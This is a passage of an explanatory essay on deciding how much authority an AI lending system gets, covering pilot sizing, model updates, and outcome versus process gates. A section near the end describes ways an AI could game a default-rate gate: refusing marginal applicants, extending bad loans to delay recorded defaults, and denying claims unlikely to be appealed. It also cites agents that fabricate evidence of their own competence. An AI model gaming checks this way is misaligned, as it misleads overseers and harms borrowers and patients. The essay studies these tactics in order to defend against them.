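The middle band, 52 to 58 defaults, works like the Basel yellow zone. In this band, the lender should continue the pilot and use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks. If the lender instead promoted every AI that it couldn't show to be bad, one with a 5.5% default rate would pass 21% of the time instead of 4%. The 306 limit for full cohorts comes from the earlier calculation for slightly correlated defaults.

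A minimum number of cases does not guarantee enough evidence. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) uses a rule for simulated aircraft that requires at least 30 landings and a 95% probability that the controller's success rate is at least 95%. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, 30 successful landings in a row would bring that probability to only 80%, and the controller would need 58 in a row to meet the requirement.

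The lender can also limit the size of loans as well as their number, since an AI might be ready to approve more small loans but not larger ones. In discussing laboratory robots, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that no single "autonomy level" captures what a system may do, and recommends setting stop conditions before each trial.

Withdrawing authority needs its own procedure for decisions that the AI has made but that have not yet taken effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that an agent queues just before the agent's limit falls. The system should check the order against the new limit before carrying it out. Similarly, if the lender withdraws the AI's authority on Monday, a person should review any loan that the AI approved on Friday but the lender has not yet paid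 out.

### How large the pilot should be

Suppose the AI's true default rate is 5.5% instead of 4%, and the loans are larger than in earlier examples, so each default costs $5,000. At full volume, the lender makes 24,000 loans in the 12 months before the first cohort matures. The extra 1.5 percentage points add 360 defaults and $1.8 million in eventual losses.

A pilot of 200 loans a month takes about six months to make the 1,180 loans needed, and the last of them take another 12 months to mature. Over those 18 months, the AI makes about 3,600 loans, with 54 extra defaults that cost the lender $270,000. This loss is 85% smaller, but the lender waits longer for the result.

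In general, a pilot of m loans a month takes 12 + 1,180/m months. Each loan costs an average of $75 more than it should (1.5% of $5,000), so the extra losses are $75 × (12m + 1,180):

| Loans a month | Months until the verdict | Extra losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 36 | $130,000 |
| 100 | 24 | $180,000 |
| 200 | 18 | $270,000 |
| 500 | 14 | $540,000 |
| 2,000 | 13 | $1.9 million |

Even the smallest pilot would cost about $90,000, because the lender has to make 1,180 loans to get the evidence. Cutting the pilot below 200 loans a month would save little and lengthen the delay sharply.

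A pilot also costs the lender money if the AI is good. Suppose the AI matches the underwriters' 4% default rate and saves $10 of staff time per loan. The cap leaves 1,800 loans a month with the underwriters, so over 18 months the lender gives up $324,000 in savings. If the AI is bad, the pilot avoids about $1.5 million of losses. Ignoring the chance of a wrong verdict, the pilot is worthwhile if the lender thinks the chance that the AI is bad is above about 17%. If a good AI would save $75 per loan, that threshold rises to about 61%.

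The 1,180 figure holds only if borrowers default independently. A recession or boom affects many borrowers at once, so it could make a good AI fail or a bad one pass. Randomly splitting applications between the AI and underwriters, as described earlier, removes much of this risk. If a tenth of the applications go to the AI, the lender needs about 1,320 AI loans, which adds less than a month.

### When the AI changes before its loans mature

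An 18-month pilot works only if the lender uses the same AI throughout. If it installs a new version every four months, each version makes only 800 pilot loans, too few to judge it by. By the time the first version's loans begin to mature, the fourth version is already in use. Combining the results of all the versions would give enough loans, but the lender might not notice one bad version among several good ones.

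The lender could freeze the AI until the verdict. The result would then apply to the system in use, but the lender would give up 18 months of improvements and might still have to fix a security fault. If the lender buys the AI from another company, it would also need a contract that prevents unannounced updates. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns that vendors may be able to change a medical AI significantly after adoption without the same scrutiny again.

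Another option is to treat every update as a new decision-maker. Shajari argues that an agent's authority should not automatically carry over when its model, instructions or tools change, even if its name and login stay the same. *Soei* (2026) similarly proposes that coding agents automatically lose a level of autonomy if a model upgrade pushes an error measure past its limit. Strictly treating every update as a new decision-maker would keep a frequently updated AI in the pilot indefinitely.

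A less strict rule would depend on how many decisions the update changes. The lender could run the last quarter's applications through the new version. If 5,880 of its 6,000 approvals match the old version's, those borrowers' outcomes will still be useful evidence, provided that the lender offers them the same terms. Even if 20% of the 120 new borrowers default, the overall default rate will rise only from 4% to about 4.3%. An update that replaces half of the borrowers should go back to the pilot.

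The lender could also run the old and new versions on the same applications. Suppose both would approve the same 5,800 people in a quarter, and each would approve another 200 whom the other would refuse. If 20% of the old version's 200 would default, compared with 10% of the new version's, the new version would have 20 fewer defaults, lowering the overall default rate by only a third of a percentage point. The lender would need about 44,000 loans in each of two random groups to detect that difference.

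But the lender could approve everyone whom either version would approve, and then compare the 200 borrowers approved by only one version with the 200 approved by only the other. It would need only about 156 loans in each group, because it would ignore the 5,800 borrowers whom both versions approve and who can't help show which is better. The lender would still have to wait a year for the outcomes, and it would make 200 more loans a quarter than either version recommends.

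*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines several of these ideas. A proposed update stays frozen while it goes through an audit and then a limited trial, and the system returns to the old version if the trial fails. According to the paper, going back leaves any irreversible effects outside the system in place. If our lender restored its old AI, it would still hold the loans the new one had approved.

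It is unclear which approach works best. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review of AI used to schedule work, found less direct evidence on retesting systems after a change than on whether they work initially. The most practical choice for our lender is probably to freeze the version with authority, test candidates alongside it, and combine minor improvements into one update a year.

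### Passing the gate without making better decisions

Once an AI system's authority depends on a default rate, anyone who benefits from the system gaining authority has a reason to lower that rate by means other than better decisions. The AI may do the same without intending to, because training rewarded a low default rate.

One way to lower the default rate is to refuse marginal applicants, as the cautious lender did earlier. If 330 of the AI's 6,000 borrowers default, including 180 of the riskiest 2,000, refusing those 2,000 lowers its default rate from 5.5% to 3.75%, enough to pass the gate. To prevent the AI from passing this way, the lender can compare it with underwriters who must approve the same share of similar applicants. Approving some applicants at random can show which kinds of borrowers who would repay are being refused by both the AI and the underwriters.

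Another way is to extend bad loans. If the AI also manages late payments, it could give 60 struggling borrowers enough extra time to push their defaults past month 12. The recorded total would fall from 330 to 270, below the limit of 306. The lender should therefore have someone else grant extensions. It should follow each extended loan until the borrower defaults or makes, say, six payments in a row, and until then count the loan as a default for the gate. The same rule has to apply to the underwriters' loans, or it would penalise the AI for extensions that helped.

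An insurer's AI can do something similar by denying claims from patients who are unlikely to appeal. Suppose it wrongly denies 1,000 claims and every appeal succeeds. If half of the patients appeal, the insurer records 500 mistakes, but if only 2% do, it records 20. The remedy is again an independent review of a random sample of all denials, but with extra cases from groups who seldom appeal and the results weighted to correct for those extra cases.

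The lender may not have thought of every trick. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers agents that can manufacture evidence of their own competence, and proposes a fixed ceiling on authority that no evidence can raise. An agent can still earn more authority below the ceiling through good results. The paper proves that the agent's actions stay within the ceiling even if all the evidence is false. Our lender might set the ceiling at 2,000 loans a month and $25,000 a loan. This limits the damage, but the damage could still be large, because the $1.8 million loss in the earlier example would occur entirely within this ceiling.

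### Keeping training and judging apart

The lender will also want to retrain its AI on the outcomes of its loans. If the lender then tests the new version on those same loans, the AI may do well because it has learned which of those borrowers defaulted. It could pass the test and still make worse decisions about new applicants.

Trying many versions creates a similar problem even if none of them has memorised anything. An AI with a true default rate of 5.5% has only a 4% chance of passing the pilot. But if the lender tests 20 such versions, each on its own 1,180 loans, there is a 56% chance that at least one will pass. Before giving authority to a version that passes, the lender should test it again on new loans.

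*READY or Not* (2026), which tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical cases, used one set of cases to develop the systems and another to decide how much they could do alone. The split was the same for every system, so no case used to develop one system was used to judge another. A lender can separate its development and test cases by time. After using a cohort to judge an AI, it can train the next version on that cohort and judge the new version on a later one. This makes the training data older, but the lender will most need an unbiased test when conditions are changing.

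### Whether agents act on late feedback themselves

Two sets of simulations from late 2026 suggest that a lender shouldn't count on a capable agent to notice its own bad loans and change its decisions before it reaches the gate's limit.

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models buy stock for simulated food wholesalers over 90 days. In many of the simulations, a restaurant or caterer that received too little ordered less in the following weeks. The model could prevent this by paying for emergency supplies. Only three models earned more on average than a simple buying rule, which made $6,412. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a program based on expert practice made $10,795.

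The researchers examined 323 runs by nine of the models in which short deliveries reduced later orders. In 69 runs (21.4%), the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. It also protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 runs (3.7%). In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and did not turn on the protection until day 71.

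The other 96.3% of runs were not all failures, because some agents protected their customers early and so had less to notice. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had covered 93.5% of its customers' products by day 14. The agents' written forecasts are clearer evidence that agents did not always act on what they had diagnosed. In 107 of 136 cases, the agent stocked less than 60% of the demand it had predicted. When the researchers replayed 50 cases in which two of the models had noted a need for more stock, ordering that stock increased the business's net value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

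Training helped an agent act more consistently. Bansal and colleagues at Oro AI trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, and tested it on a business it had not seen. After training, the model withdrew customers' protection 1.0 times a run, down from 5.8, although it recognised the effects of empty shelves about as often as before. Its average profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain may have been due to chance.

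Ding and Feng (2026) tested slower feedback in *SlowLab*. An agent had a year to find the best way to run a simulated greenhouse with four compartments. Each crop took 180 days, and the agent could not change the growing conditions after planting. On 48 test sites, three low-cost models recommended settings that earned between 28.02 and 29.62 euros per square metre. A standard grower's setting earned 29.34 without any experiments, and a conventional optimisation program that started from that setting earned 33.62.

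The agents could read measurements during the season, but in at least 94% of the runs with this option they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so the readings could not influence their next planting. This seems to have hurt their results little, because the optimisation program used the readings to plant some crops midway through the year and gained nothing from them. The agents' larger problems were where they started and which settings they tried. Giving their final evidence to other models, or to the optimisation program, did not produce significantly better recommendations.

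The comparison favoured the optimisation program, which had the grower's setting and data from other sites. The gap also shrank when Ding and Feng changed an assumption about heat loss, and stronger models might do better. Both studies used simulations, and neither involved loans. But Bansal and colleagues included some of the strongest current models, which often failed to act on what they had written. If our lender's AI reports that recent borrowers look riskier, staff should check whether it has changed its approvals.

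### Gating on outcomes or on process

A process gate depends on how a system makes decisions, such as how often experts agree with it or whether it follows the rules. Utah is using one for an AI from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. They then check 5–10% each month, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase.

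In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew prescriptions, TechTarget reports. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the state has begun an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewals require a fresh clinical assessment.

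Agreement with these doctors shows that the AI acts much as they would, but it doesn't show that patients do well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says that most outcome measures will come in later phases, once there is more evidence of safety. That order makes sense because serious harm should be rare. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 500, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 250 patients. A doctor reading the files, however, could notice a dangerous drug combination in the first week.

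The state has used a similar design for an AI that prescribes acne creams. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also set up a network of independent evaluators for its newer pilots.

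A process gate's main advantage is speed. It can also cover refusals, whose outcomes may never be observed, and it does not count bad luck against a sensible decision. Its main weakness is that reviewers can approve bad decisions, as the AI judge did in Park and Choi's website experiment. Weber and Taneja add that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting test cases. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted faults, a recorded correction rate of 6% suggests that about 10% of decisions need correcting.

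Outcomes are the better basis for widening an AI system's authority when decisions are numerous and similar, the harm from each mistake is tolerable, and someone independent can record the result. Small consumer loans meet these conditions. Card-fraud blocking comes close, although a bank would have to let some suspicious payments through to learn whether they were genuine. In both cases, an AI that reviewers find convincing can still lose money, and the organisation can discover this at a tolerable cost.

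For prescriptions, expert review should carry more weight, because many patients could be harmed before there were enough outcomes to judge the system. Review should also carry more weight for insurance denials, because appeals reveal few of the mistakes and independent reviewers can judge a claim without waiting for an appeal. A bank that makes 50 large business loans a year also has to rely mainly on review, since it would need decades of outcomes to detect a moderate rise in defaults.

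Some faults should lead to withdrawal whatever the outcomes are. If our lender finds that its AI refuses divorced applicants because they are divorced, it should suspend the AI that day, even if the default rate is exactly 4%.
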